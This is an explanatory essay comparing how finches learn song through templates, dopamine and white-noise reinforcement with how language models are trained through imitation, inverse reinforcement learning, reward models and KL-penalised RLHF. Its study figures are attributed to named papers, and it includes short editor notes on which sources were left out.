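Removing dopamine impairs learning. In *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain*, McGregor and colleagues (2022) trained Bengalese finches to change pitch by stimulating their skin instead of playing noise. They then used a toxin to destroy dopamine fibres in the Area X of five birds. The birds' pitch still varied as much from rendition to rendition as before, but they no longer learned which variations to favour.

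Saravanan and colleagues found that dopamine depletion also disrupted Bengalese finches' ability to correct pitch errors that they heard through headphones. A bird that hears himself singing too low could in principle work out the correction directly, without trying variations and seeing which does better. Chen and Goldberg call it surprising that birds appear to rely on dopamine for this kind of correction.

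The causal evidence for juveniles is less specific. Drugs that block dopamine receptors slow their copying, so dopamine is necessary. But the drugs act on every rendition in a session, so these experiments cannot show that the rise in dopamine after a particular good rendition made the bird repeat it. To show that, researchers would have to raise or lower dopamine after chosen renditions in a practising juvenile and see whether his song changes accordingly. The dissertation lists an experiment of this kind among its future directions.

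### Several syllables at once

The actor-critic account is easiest to follow for one syllable and one target, but a finch has to learn several syllables. Toutounji, Zai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning the sound inventory of a complex vocal skill* that the standard model with a single actor cannot explain how efficiently the bird learns them. Real finches seem to move each sound towards a similar-sounding target, even if that target belongs elsewhere in the song. In an earlier version of the model, the bird instead compares each sound with whatever the tutor sang at the same place in the sequence.

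The proposed remedy is a separate actor for each sound in the bird's repertoire, all working for one shared reward. For each target syllable $i$, the model finds whichever of the bird's sounds $j$ matches it best, and then adds up those best matches:

$$R = \sum_i \max_j R_{ij}$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the reward for matching target $i$ with sound $j$. Suppose a bird has two sounds and two targets, and a perfect match is worth 1. If both sounds copy the first target, he scores 1 for it and nothing for the second. If each copies a different target, he scores 2. The sounds compete for targets, but the shared total rewards the bird for covering all of them.

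Toutounji and colleagues tested this on eight young zebra finches that had learned a song of two syllables, A and B. The birds then heard a new song in which one syllable was two semitones higher than B and another was two semitones lower. Seven of the eight birds shifted B to one of the new targets and shifted a call, a short sound normally made outside song, to the other. In all eight cases, the multiple-actor model matched sounds to targets as the bird did. The model that compares sounds by position did so in only three.

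Their other main finding is that models fitted to the learning of single syllables usually explained it best when the reward fell to almost nothing for sounds too far from the target. These models predict that a finch cannot learn a distant target by gradually changing the syllable he has.

To test it, the researchers gave six birds a target four semitones from B. None moved B towards it. In five birds, a call or other sound already closer to the target moved there instead and partly or fully replaced B in the song. The sixth bird had no such sound and never learned the target.

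The groups were small, and the experiments measured only pitch. In the four-semitone test, the short-range reward predicted learning better than longer-range rewards in five of six birds, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model's most distinctive prediction about dopamine is also untested. If one syllable already covers a target, dopamine should no longer reinforce changes that bring a second syllable closer to it. In the simple account, each syllable has its own error signal, so the other syllables would not affect it.

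### Ranking what the bird has sung

The dopamine signal indicates only whether a rendition went better or worse than expected. It doesn't specify a correction, such as raising the pitch, or supply a variant the bird has not yet sung. He can find out which way to change his song only by singing versions on either side of his average and having dopamine favour one side.

A bird can still learn to sing outside his starting range. At the start of learning, the pitch of a typical syllable in Toutounji and colleagues' birds had a standard deviation of about 0.35 semitones. If the variation follows a bell curve, a target two semitones away is nearly six standard deviations from the average, and a bird would sing it by chance far less than once in a million renditions. Most of the birds reached it because versions slightly closer to the target earned slightly more reward, so the average pitch moved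 towards it and the next day's variation was centred on the new average. When the target was four semitones away, even the closest versions of syllable B apparently earned too little reward to stand out from the rest, and its pitch did not shift.

<!-- Note for the editor: I did not use S2. The refusal of the Kasdin article said not to look for it elsewhere, and S2 is a copy of the same article. The account of that study rests on the figures in your brief, with S1 and S8, so it is shorter than "in full", and those figures may predate the correction. -->

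## Which part of a language model's training resembles the template, and which the finished song?

A male zebra finch gets both a template and a song from his tutor. He has the template, which he judges his singing against, by about day 35, and the song by about day 90. A language model gets only an imitation prior, which can already write text, so the two systems can be paired in more than one way. The template might correspond to the reward model, since both are used to score behaviour, or to the pretrained model, since both come from copying. Alternatively, the crystallized song might correspond to the model just before RLHF. The choice determines whether experiments on juveniles or adults are the relevant evidence.

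### The template as a reward model

Brudner's doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Analysis of Zebra Finch Song Copying and Learning* (2021), treats the template as the parameters of a reward function. The reward is usually larger the closer a young bird's sound comes to his tutor's. Like the template, a reward model scores behaviour that it cannot produce.

A reward model learns from people's comparisons, but a finch has to work out what counts as good singing just from hearing his tutor's song many times.

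In machine learning this is the problem of *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it, while the inverse version starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, state the problem in terms of a cost $c$, which is a reward with its sign reversed:

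$$\max_c \Big[ \min_\pi \big( \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - H(\pi) \big) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[c] \Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$ is the average cost of following policy $\pi$, and $H(\pi)$ measures how varied that policy is. The inner step finds the policy that best combines low average cost with variety. The outer step picks the cost function that makes the expert's average cost as low as possible relative to that policy's. Ho and Ermon proved that, with no restrictions on the cost function, reinforcement learning using the chosen function reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly.

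*Behavioural cloning* copies an expert directly, by training a learner to predict the expert's action in each situation. Pretraining does this with tokens. Cloning usually needs a lot of data, because a small mistake takes the learner into situations the expert never met, where it makes more mistakes. The drawback of inverse reinforcement learning is that the cost it learns "does not directly tell the learner how to act", as Ho and Ermon put it. Konishi's deaf sparrows similarly had a memory of song that they could not turn into singing.

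A language model can copy text directly because the actions it has to learn are the tokens themselves. A young finch hears a song but cannot observe the muscle commands that produced it. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* points out that conventional machine imitation needs demonstrations performed, in effect, on the student's own body, for instance by a person steering a robot remotely. Without such demonstrations, a finch has to find the commands by trial and error, using a reward.

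*Adversarial imitation*, which Ho and Ermon introduced, trains the reward and the policy together. A program called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner gets more reward as its behaviour becomes more like the expert's.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) applied the idea to a language model with three billion parameters. The discriminator uses eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is, to estimate the probability $D$ that the answer is one of the demonstrations. The reward is $\ln D$, so an answer with a $D$ of 0.9 gets a reward of −0.11, and one with a $D$ of 0.1 gets −2.30. The training also included a KL penalty.

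They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The figures are the share of comparisons, leaving out ties, in which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Learned reward only | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Copying, then learned reward | 65.5% | 85.8% |

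The learned reward did better than copying with few examples but worse with more. Its advantage at 500 demonstrations came entirely from answers written for adults; copying did better on answers for children. Adding the learned reward after copying helped with both the smaller and larger sets of examples. These results are at least consistent with the idea that a template is a good way to learn from few examples. But the judge was another language model, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 rather than from people, and the reward relied partly on ready-made helpfulness and harmlessness ratings rather than on the examples alone.

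Another of their experiments is closer to the problem a practising bird faces. They trained discriminators that were fairly good at telling demonstrations from a model's own answers, then used them to choose the best of 16 answers by that model. The chosen answer beat a random one only 58.2 per cent of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too alike. Whatever the reason, a finch needs to rank its own attempts, which is a different task from recognising an expert.

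Other researchers have built rewards for language models from demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that they usually do so because human comparisons are expensive and noisy, and because collecting them can raise privacy concerns. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a reward model trained without human comparisons picked the better answer on a standard test more often than the fine-tuned model it started from.

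The template still differs from a discriminator, which needs samples of the learner's own behaviour and usually needs retraining as the learner improves. A finch can memorise a song before he has sung much of anything. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes an older kind of reward based on the distance between the learner's behaviour and the teacher's, and the template is more like that in this respect. The leftover activity in the predictive-cancellation model is roughly this kind of distance.

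One song is also compatible with many rewards, so a learner has to bring some assumptions. Brudner cites work by Tchernichovski and colleagues (2021) in which young finches that heard unusually simple songs were more likely to add improvised sounds. Limits on what a bird can sing do not easily explain these additions. Brudner takes the additions as a sign that the bird's inherited expectations are part of the template.

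### The template as a pretrained model

A pretrained language model differs from a songbird's template because it can produce text as well as score it, while the template can only score song. Multiplying the model's token probabilities together scores a whole text, and sampling tokens one after another produces a new one. Pretraining does resemble memorising a tutor's song in that both come first and both store examples.

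The finch therefore acquires his imitation prior through practice, after he has memorized the template. A language model acquires its prior mostly by copying human text, with no reward, so "imitation before reinforcement" describes it fairly literally. If the dopamine account is right, reinforcement shapes the finch's song in both stages, first according to how well the song matches the template and then through the reward an experimenter adds.

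### The adult song as the model before RLHF

Brudner calls adult song "a fully learned policy", one that assigns a vocal action to each moment of the song. An experimenter can then reinforce something the tutor never taught, such as a higher pitch on one syllable, by playing white noise over the low-pitched renditions. This is the closest match to RLHF, in which a model that already writes fluently is trained with an external reward. A juvenile has not yet learned the song, and his reward comes from the example he is copying, so the useful comparison in his case is between the template and the reward model.

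Hisey, Kearney and Mooney (2018) concluded in *A common neural circuit mechanism* that one circuit from the VTA to the basal ganglia supports both juvenile copying and adult learning from noise. They tested this by destroying dopamine-releasing neurons, blocking dopamine receptors and stimulating dopamine fibres with light. Similarly, developers can use the same training algorithm with different rewards. Brudner still describes the exact relationship between adult and juvenile learning as unknown.

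It is unclear whether white noise is an outside reward. Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg (2018), in *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, gave adult male zebra finches a choice of two perches. When landing on one perch set off a strobe light, six birds made 81 per cent of their landings on the other. When landing set off a 75-millisecond burst of noise, five birds spent 86 per cent of their perch time on the noisy perch. Yet the same noise, played over low-pitched versions of a syllable, raised its pitch by about 9 Hz a day. Strobe light used in place of the noise had no detectable effect on pitch.

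So finches seem to treat the noise as a mistake in the song, not just as something unpleasant. That makes it less like a new reward model than like tampering with the input to the existing one. Two findings limit this comparison. The skin stimulation in *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain* changed Bengalese finches' pitch without any sound, and light that alters dopamine does the same in zebra finches. Outside signals can evidently change song by other routes, though not by every route.

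| In the finch | In the language model | What they share | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Reward model | Each scores behaviour but cannot produce it | The template comes from an example, not from comparisons |
| Template | Pretrained model | Both come from copying | The template cannot produce song |
| Crystallized song | Model before RLHF | Both are working behaviour learned by copying | The finch learned his through reinforced practice |
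| Outside reward for an adult | Reward in RLHF | Both can favour behaviour the examples did not | White noise may register as a singing error |

### Earlier links between the fields

Neuroscientists were using reinforcement learning to explain birdsong long before RLHF existed. In *A Novel Reinforcement Model of Birdsong Vocalization Learning*, Doya and Sejnowski (1995) built a simulated bird with stored templates for five syllables of a real zebra finch song. The program slightly changed the connections from HVC to RA, produced a syllable and scored how well it matched the template. If the score was above the recent average, the program kept the change. It also tracked which changes had helped and biased later changes in the same direction, and learning was "hopelessly slow" without that record.

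After 200 to 300 trials, the simulated syllables scored 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. A second simulated bird, tutored with the first one's song, reached 0.96, probably because the crude artificial vocal organ could not make all the sounds of a real finch but could make those of an identical one. Doya and Sejnowski simplified the problem a good deal by assuming that the templates and the order of syllables were already in place, and by scoring each syllable separately. Their simulation covers a juvenile's practice and has no outside reward.

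Brudner takes the comparison further, treating the template as the reward function and the song as the policy, and develops ways to measure both in real juvenile birds. This work is meant to test a theory of the basal ganglia, so it links song learning to reinforcement learning in general rather than to language models. *Weight Transfer in the Reinforcement Learning Model of Songbird Acquisition* models the same circuit and expresses the hope that such work will inform machine learning for human language.

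Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, make the most direct connection to AI. They ask how a brain could come to compute an abstract reward learned from others, such as a cultural or aesthetic value, and offer the songbird as a well-studied example. They suggest that other species, including humans, may compute some rewards similarly. More broadly, they propose working out the brain's reward functions, partly through inverse reinforcement learning, and using them to specify what AI systems should aim for. They acknowledge that more than one reward can usually explain the same behaviour and that the method has so far worked only on small problems.

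Finch song is one of those small problems. Toutounji and colleagues inferred the range of a bird's reward from his progress, which is close to inverse reinforcement learning. Like Mineault and colleagues, they are interested in where a reward comes from or what form it takes, which is a separate question from how a second reward affects a finished song.

### Differences that limit the comparison

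A finch has one short song, and the context for each sound is little more than the time since the song began. At the 5-to-10-millisecond precision that Chen and Goldberg give, a one-second song divides into at most 200 moments. A language model's context is all the text so far, and users will send it prompts that weren't in its training. Pitch changes caused by noise often stay within part of a single syllable, whereas rewarding a model's answers to some prompts can change its answers to others. Finch experiments provide almost no evidence about that kind of spread.

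Most experiments on adult birds reward them only for changing pitch. Pitch is a single number, so a bird that cannot yet reach the target can sing slightly closer to it. Written answers often have no such intermediate steps. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a nearly correct program may fail every test.

Learning by reinforcement may also change different parts of the system in songbirds and language models. Chen and Goldberg note that deleting the actor from a machine-learning system would ruin its performance, but a finch's song survives damage to Area X because learned changes move into the motor pathway over days. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually adjusts the same weights that hold the copied behaviour.

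An adult finch goes on judging his own song while an experimenter reinforces it. The frozen reference that engineers use in RLHF provides no such judgment, because the penalty applies to any move away from it, whether or not the new answers are better. If a finch had copied his tutor imperfectly, a template would favour the tutor's song, while a frozen reference would favour the finch's own flawed version. Finches may also have something like a frozen reference. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* distinguishes the memory of the tutor from "motor templates" of the bird's own song, which researchers have suggested an adult needs to keep his song stable.

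## How far can outside reinforcement move a crystallized song?

Even a crystallized song varies slightly from one rendition to the next. In an adult Bengalese finch, the pitch of a syllable usually stays within a per cent or two of its average. Many neuroscientists regarded this variation as noise that the nervous system could not control. Tumer and Brainard (2007), in *Performance variability enables adaptive plasticity of 'crystallized' adult birdsong*, tested whether adults could use it to keep learning by trial and error.

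### Punishing one side of the range

At the University of California, San Francisco, a computer measured the pitch of one syllable as each bird sang it, then played a short burst of white noise over either the higher or the lower renditions. The birds moved the syllable's pitch up or down, away from the noise. This took about 600 renditions, or half a day of singing, and the shift levelled off within three days. The rest of the song stayed the same, and the pitch returned to its original range once the noise stopped.

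With a fixed threshold, a bird that escapes most of the noise has little reason to change the syllable further. Tumer and Brainard therefore also moved the threshold in steps. According to UCSF's *Songbirds offer clues to highly practiced motor skills in humans*, the birds ended up singing the syllable in a range that did not overlap with the original. Tumer said such big changes were possible, "but you have to do it incrementally".

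Sober and Brainard (2012), in *Vocal learning is constrained by the statistics of sensorimotor experience*, cite this work as evidence that Bengalese finches can change their pitch by 150 cents or more. A change of 150 cents is one and a half semitones, or about 9 per cent in frequency.

An outside reward can move a bird beyond his imitation prior, to pitches he was not singing when training began. But at each step, some of his renditions already escaped the noise. Experimenters usually set the threshold to ensure this. In *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain*, for example, a fifth of a bird's starting renditions escaped the skin stimulation. In *Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird*, the researchers reset the threshold each day, usually close to the previous day's median pitch. Every zebra finch shifted his pitch by at least one standard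 deviation.

Reinforcement can also change the order in which a Bengalese finch sings his syllables. *Songbirds can learn flexible contextual control over syllable sequencing* describes a bird that sang "ab" followed by "d" about two-thirds of the time in both yellow and green light. The experimenters then played white noise over "ab-d" in yellow light and over "ab-c" in green light. After two weeks, he sang "ab-d" 37 per cent of the time in yellow light and 83 per cent in green. Both sequences were already in his song, so he only had to learn when to use each.

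### Averaging the renditions that escaped

Like the dopamine signal, a burst of noise doesn't indicate a better pitch. To find out how a bird arrives at a new pitch, Charlesworth, Brainard and two colleagues repeated the experiment and compared the learned pitch with the renditions that had escaped the noise. UCSF's *Songbird's Strategy for Changing Its Tune Could Inform Rehab Efforts* (2011) reports that the birds learned the average of hundreds of successful renditions. After several hundred attempts, they avoided the noise about 80 per cent of the time.

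Suppose a bird sings a syllable at 2,960, 2,980, 3,000, 3,020 and 3,040 Hz, and noise covers any rendition below 3,005 Hz. Two renditions escape the noise, and their average is 3,030 Hz. If he adopts that as his new average and varies as much as before, he will sing at 2,990, 3,010, 3,030, 3,050 and 3,070 Hz. Four of these five escape, which happens to match the 80 per cent in the experiment.

The experimenter raises the threshold to 3,035 Hz. The renditions at 3,050 and 3,070 Hz escape, so the average moves to 3,060 Hz. A third threshold of 3,065 Hz moves the average to 3,090 Hz, and the bird's lowest rendition is then 3,050 Hz, higher than anything he sang at the start. If the experimenter had started at 3,065 Hz, no rendition would have escaped, leaving no successes to average.

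The example assumes that the variation stays the same size as the average moves. Zai, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the motor exploration in reinforcement learning*, found support for this in 18 adult zebra finches, whose random variation was about as large during white-noise training as before it.

Charlesworth and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which the computer measured pitch near both the beginning and the end of a syllable about a tenth of a second long. The birds avoided the noise by starting lower than usual and ending higher. An average of the successful renditions would also start lower and end higher, if the bird keeps track of pitch throughout the syllable.

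Because the bird averages its successful renditions, it will also learn any feature they share that has nothing to do with escaping the noise. Brainard compares this to B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which received food at random and came to repeat whatever they had been doing when it arrived.

### Which variation counts?

In nine of the 18 zebra finches that Zai and colleagues studied, a larger share of renditions triggered noise in the evening than in the morning, which a simple averaging rule does not predict. Each bird's pitch tends to rise or fall over the course of a day, and in these nine birds it moved in the opposite direction from the training. They still improved from one day to the next, but within a day they seemed to repeat their failures.

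Zai and colleagues propose that a bird learns only from random variation that his brain adds on purpose. Let $p_t$ be the pitch of rendition $t$. In their model,

$$p_t = V_t + b_t + \epsilon_t, \qquad b_t = (1-\delta)\,b_{t-1} + \alpha\, R_{t-1}\,\epsilon_{t-1}$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is the deliberate random variation and $b_t$ is the shift learned so far. $V_t$ covers everything else, including the syllable's usual pitch, the daily pattern and slow drift. The reward $R$ is −1 if a rendition triggers noise and 0 if it does not. The learning rate $\alpha$ averaged 0.003, and $\delta$ is a weak pull towards the original song.

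If a random variation of −20 Hz triggers noise, the learned shift rises by 0.003 × 20, or 0.06 Hz. Learning takes hundreds of renditions because each one has so little effect. The researchers got similar results when they scored an escape as 1 and noise as 0, so that only successes counted. The recordings are therefore little evidence that birds learn from successes rather than failures.

The deliberate variation made up an average of 61 per cent of the total variance in pitch, ranging from 41 to 91 per cent across birds. A bird may therefore be able to learn from only part of the variation in a recording of his song.

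The model also indicates how quickly learning slows as success becomes rare. Suppose for simplicity that all the variation is deliberate and follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If noise covers every rendition below a threshold $z$ standard deviations above the average, the average upward push per rendition is

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

The push is greatest when half the renditions escape, and 70 per cent as strong when only a fifth do. With the threshold three standard deviations from the mean, about one rendition in 740 escapes and the push is 1 per cent of its maximum. Zai and colleagues' simulations, which used the values fitted to each bird, agree with the calculated difference between a half and a fifth. The simulated birds moved 4.7 Hz a day when the threshold was reset each day to the median, and 3.4 Hz a day when it was set so that only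 a fifth of the previous day's renditions would have escaped.

When Zai and colleagues asked 14 people to repeat the syllable "da" and punished some pitches with white noise, they made 103 sudden jumps in pitch of more than 5 per cent. None of the finches made a jump that large. Five people jumped more often during the noise than before it, so some may have used jumps to search for a pitch that avoided the noise.

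### Errors heard through headphones

Sober and Brainard changed how the whole song sounded to the bird, instead of punishing chosen renditions of a normal song with white noise. They fitted six adult male Bengalese finches with miniature headphones that played each bird's voice back to him within a hundredth of a second, with the pitch shifted up or down. A bird who heard himself 100 cents too low could reduce the error to 60 cents by singing 40 cents higher.

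Each shift lasted at least 14 days, and the birds went at least a month without any shift before the next experiment. The 300-cent shift changed the song least, the opposite of what would be expected if larger errors produced larger corrections. The table gives the level at which the fitted learning curves flattened out and a measure of overlap, which is explained below.

| Shift in what the bird heard | Fitted correction | Share of the error corrected | Overlap if pitch followed a bell curve |
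|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 30.4 cents | 61% | 74% |
| 100 cents | 39.5 cents | 40% | 31% |
| 150 cents | 49.5 cents | 33% | 7% |
| 300 cents | 4.7 cents | 2% | Less than 0.01% |

The difference between the 100-cent and 150-cent corrections was not statistically significant. The 300-cent result comes from only three experiments. Sober and Brainard excluded a fourth because the bird's syllable changed so much that they could not measure its pitch reliably. A large shift can therefore disrupt a song without producing a useful correction.

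They explained the pattern by comparing the pitches a bird normally hears himself sing with those he hears just after the shift begins. Let $r(x)$ be the probability density of pitch $x$ in his normal song, and $\Delta$ the size of the shift. The overlap between the two distributions is

$$\text{overlap}(\Delta) = \frac{\int r(x)\,r(x+\Delta)\,dx}{\int r(x)^2\,dx}$$

The overlap is 1 when there is no shift and 0 when the two distributions have no pitches in common. Across experiments, birds corrected a share of the error roughly equal to the overlap. A bird whose shifted song overlapped by 40 per cent with his normal one would correct about 40 per cent of the error.

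The relationship between overlap and correction was statistically significant across the 13 experiments that gave a usable estimate, but mainly because of differences between shift sizes. Among birds that heard the same shift, there was little evidence that those with more overlap corrected more. The effects of overlap and error size were therefore hard to separate in these data.

### Do rare renditions matter?

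For a bell curve, the overlap formula reduces to $e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}$. The last column of the table uses this version with a standard deviation of 46 cents, which *A Bayesian Account of Vocal Adaptation to Pitch-Shifted Auditory Feedback* (Hahnloser and Narula, 2017) estimates for Bengalese finches. This version is badly wrong at 150 cents, where it gives an overlap of 7 per cent but birds corrected 33 per cent of the error.

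The real pitch distributions were not bell curves. If they had longer tails, with more renditions far from the average, a 150-cent shift would overlap more with what the birds had heard before. Rare renditions could then determine how large an error a bird can correct.

A model from Emory University gives such renditions a role in learning. In *Songbird data yields new theory for learning sensorimotor skills* (Clark, 2018), the biophysicist Ilya Nemenman explains that a bird keeps track of a range of possible commands to his vocal muscles, because even the best command does not always produce the right sound.

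Zai and colleagues dispute that long tails drive learning. In their zebra finches, the deliberate variation in single syllables fitted a bell curve well. They suggest that long tails can appear when researchers pool different syllables. For example, if half the data came from a syllable with a standard deviation of 20 cents and half from one with 80 cents, about 1.4 per cent of the pooled renditions would lie more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with 0.27 per cent for a single bell curve. Since Sober and Brainard also pooled syllables, some of the extra overlap at 150 cents may come from a few highly variable syllables.

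### Younger birds correct larger errors

If overlap matters more than the size of an error, a bird whose song varies more should be able to correct a larger error. Kelly and Sober (2014) tested this in *A simple computational principle predicts vocal adaptation dynamics*, using 13 young adult Bengalese finches with an average age of about 106 days and 11 older adults averaging 377 days. Both groups had crystallized songs, but the young adults' pitch varied more.

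| Shift | Share corrected by young adults | Share corrected by older adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cents | 52% | 40% |
| 300 cents | 32% | 2% |
| 600 cents | 1% | Not tested |

The corrections of 1 and 2 per cent were not distinguishable from zero. Young adult finches changed their song by nearly 100 cents in response to a 300-cent error, so some adults can correct at least part of an error that large. The young adults failed to correct only when the shift reached 600 cents and took the sound outside even their wider range.

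Kelly and Sober also found that young adults corrected the 100-cent error more than three times as fast as older birds. The young adults sang about twice as many syllables a day, but they still learned faster per syllable.

Kelly and Sober then fitted a model in which overlap sets both the speed and the extent of learning. It predicted the data better than a model in which every bird corrects the same fraction of an error at the same speed. That comparison is a weak test, because the earlier experiment had already shown that the fraction falls as the error grows. Better evidence for the model is that one set of parameter values worked for both ages, and fitting the young birds separately did not improve the predictions.

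Age could still affect learning, because an older bird's brain may differ in more than how much his song varies. Kelly and Sober could not test birds younger than 90 days, whose syllables were too hard to identify reliably. A juvenile makes much larger errors than an adult, but his song also varies much more, so the overlap rule might still explain how he learns from errors that an adult would ignore.

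### When a bird doubts what he hears

A bird might ignore a large error because he does not take the sound to be his own voice. Hahnloser and Narula turned this idea into a Bayesian model, in which the bird combines what he expects to hear with what he actually hears. If $h$ is the pitch he hears, the probability that he made the sound himself is

$$P(\text{self} \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid \text{self})}{P(h \mid \text{self}) + k}$$

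The term $P(h \mid \text{self})$ is the probability that he would hear that pitch if he were the singer, given the normal variation in his song and some error in his hearing. The constant $k$ represents how readily he attributes a sound to something else. He then corrects his song in proportion to the probability that the sound was his.

In Hahnloser and Narula's model, fitted to the headphone data, a bird who hears a pitch 50 cents from what he expected assigns a 97 per cent probability that the sound is his own. That probability falls to 89 per cent at 100 cents and 42 per cent at 150 cents. At 300 cents it is about two in a million, so he makes almost no correction.

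The model fits the Bengalese finch data well. But it has two adjustable values and the data cover only four sizes of shift, so the fit shows only that disbelief could produce the pattern.

In one human study, people were instructed to match a target note even if what they heard was altered. The model fitted their results best under the assumption that they treated every sound as their own voice. Hahnloser and Narula suggest that the instructions may have caused this. If so, how people respond to an error depends partly on where they think the sound came from. However, they proposed this explanation after the results were known, and finches receive no such instructions.

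### No suitable rendition, or no trust in the feedback?

The 300-cent result could also occur even if the bird believes what he hears, provided he learns by repeating renditions that sound right. A bird who hears himself 300 cents too low would have to sing 300 cents higher to sound normal. With a standard deviation of 46 cents, that is more than six standard deviations above his average, so he would almost never do it by chance and would have almost no correct-sounding renditions to repeat.

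Sober and Brainard propose both explanations and note that both could be true. In their version of the disbelief explanation, the bird relies less on his hearing and more on other information, such as the feeling of his vocal muscles. The headphone experiments cannot easily distinguish between the two explanations, because any shift that takes the sound outside the range the bird has heard also puts the rendition he needs to correct it outside the range he normally sings.

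A bird that trusted the headphones could in principle calculate the right correction, so if it fails to make it, it may well not believe what it hears. But the dopamine experiment by Saravanan and colleagues suggests that Bengalese finches may find the correction by trial and error rather than calculate it.

The white-noise experiments are better evidence that a bird needs successful renditions to learn from. Sober and Brainard note that birds learn little or nothing when noise covers every rendition. No trial-and-error learner could do better, because every pitch has the same result. When the threshold moves in steps, birds can reach a pitch that was out of range at the start. The noise has not changed, but their singing has moved close enough for some renditions to escape it.

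A finch changes his pitch to avoid white noise, even though it sounds nothing like his song. A bird that ignored every unfamiliar sound would ignore the noise too, so disbelief does not explain these results well.

One of the two explanations, the need for successful renditions, resembles the problem of coverage in language models, which cannot learn from a good answer they never sample. The other, disbelief, has no counterpart in ordinary RLHF, because training uses whatever score the reward model gives and the language model does not first check whether that score is credible. The KL penalty does not discount suspicious scores either. An older finch's failure to correct a 300-cent error is therefore poor evidence about the limits of RLHF unless experimenters can rule out disbelief.

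Kelly and Sober suggest changing how variable a bird's song sounds to him without changing his age. One version of that experiment might help separate the explanations. Headphones could first vary the pitch at random for several weeks, so that an older bird gets used to hearing himself well above and below his usual range. They would then apply a steady 300-cent shift. If he corrected it, even though his own singing had not become more variable, disbelief would be the more likely reason that other older birds fail to correct such a shift.

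<!-- Note for the editor: The Zhou and colleagues (2018) preprint was marked not to be used and I did not have the published paper, so the section covers that work only through Clark's summary, which does not mention long tails. The reasoning about long tails is my own, set beside the objection in Zai and colleagues. The figures for the speed of learning in Tumer and Brainard (600 renditions, three days) and the narrow pitch range come from the background page, not from the paper itself. -->

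## What pulls behaviour back towards what was learned by imitation?

When an experimenter stops playing white noise, a finch's pitch goes back to where it was before training. Something must therefore still pull him towards his old song even while he sings a new one. Developers of language models deliberately create a similar pull by penalising a model for moving away from its reference copy. They can write this penalty down exactly, so it is easier to analyse than whatever pulls the bird back.

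### How far the penalty lets a model move

Let $r(a)$ be the reward for answer $a$. Training with a KL penalty tries to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The first term is the average reward and the second is the KL penalty. To find the best policy, start with a candidate:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

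Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the first equation for the reward gives $r(a) = \beta \ln[\pi^*(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)] + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting that into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Since $\beta \ln Z$ is the same for every policy and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Under this best policy, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

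Suppose a good answer scores 1, every other answer scores 0, and beta is 0.2. The good answer's factor is $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model gave that answer 1 per cent of the time, the best policy gives it about 60 per cent of the time. If the reference model gave it one time in a million, the best policy gives it only about 0.015 per cent of the time.

The probability of the first answer stops rising at 60 per cent because a further increase would add more to the penalty than to the average reward. At 60 per cent, the average reward is 0.60 and the penalty is 0.42, which leaves 0.18. At 90 per cent, the reward is 0.90 but the penalty is 0.76, which leaves 0.14.

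*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) applies the same solution to models that generate images and molecules. It also restates an old result that makes the solution easier to picture. If you draw answers from the reference model, keep every answer with the top score, and keep each of the others with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, the remaining answers follow the best policy exactly.

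In the example, the procedure keeps a bad answer one time in 148. Out of 10,000 samples, it keeps all 100 good answers and about 67 of the 9,900 bad ones, so 60 per cent of the answers it keeps are good. If only one answer in a million is good, a million samples leave one good answer among about 6,700 bad ones. The procedure only discards answers, so it can never produce one that the reference model doesn't give.

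### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the solution as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior: it gives the probability of each answer before anyone has scored it. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as the evidence, and training approximates the posterior, which is the prior updated on that evidence. For two answers whose rewards differ by $\Delta r$,

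$$\ln(\text{new odds}) = \ln(\text{old odds}) + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

With a reward gap of 1 and a beta of 0.2, the reward multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by about 148. An answer that started at 1 per cent becomes the most likely one, but an answer that started at one in a million remains very unlikely.

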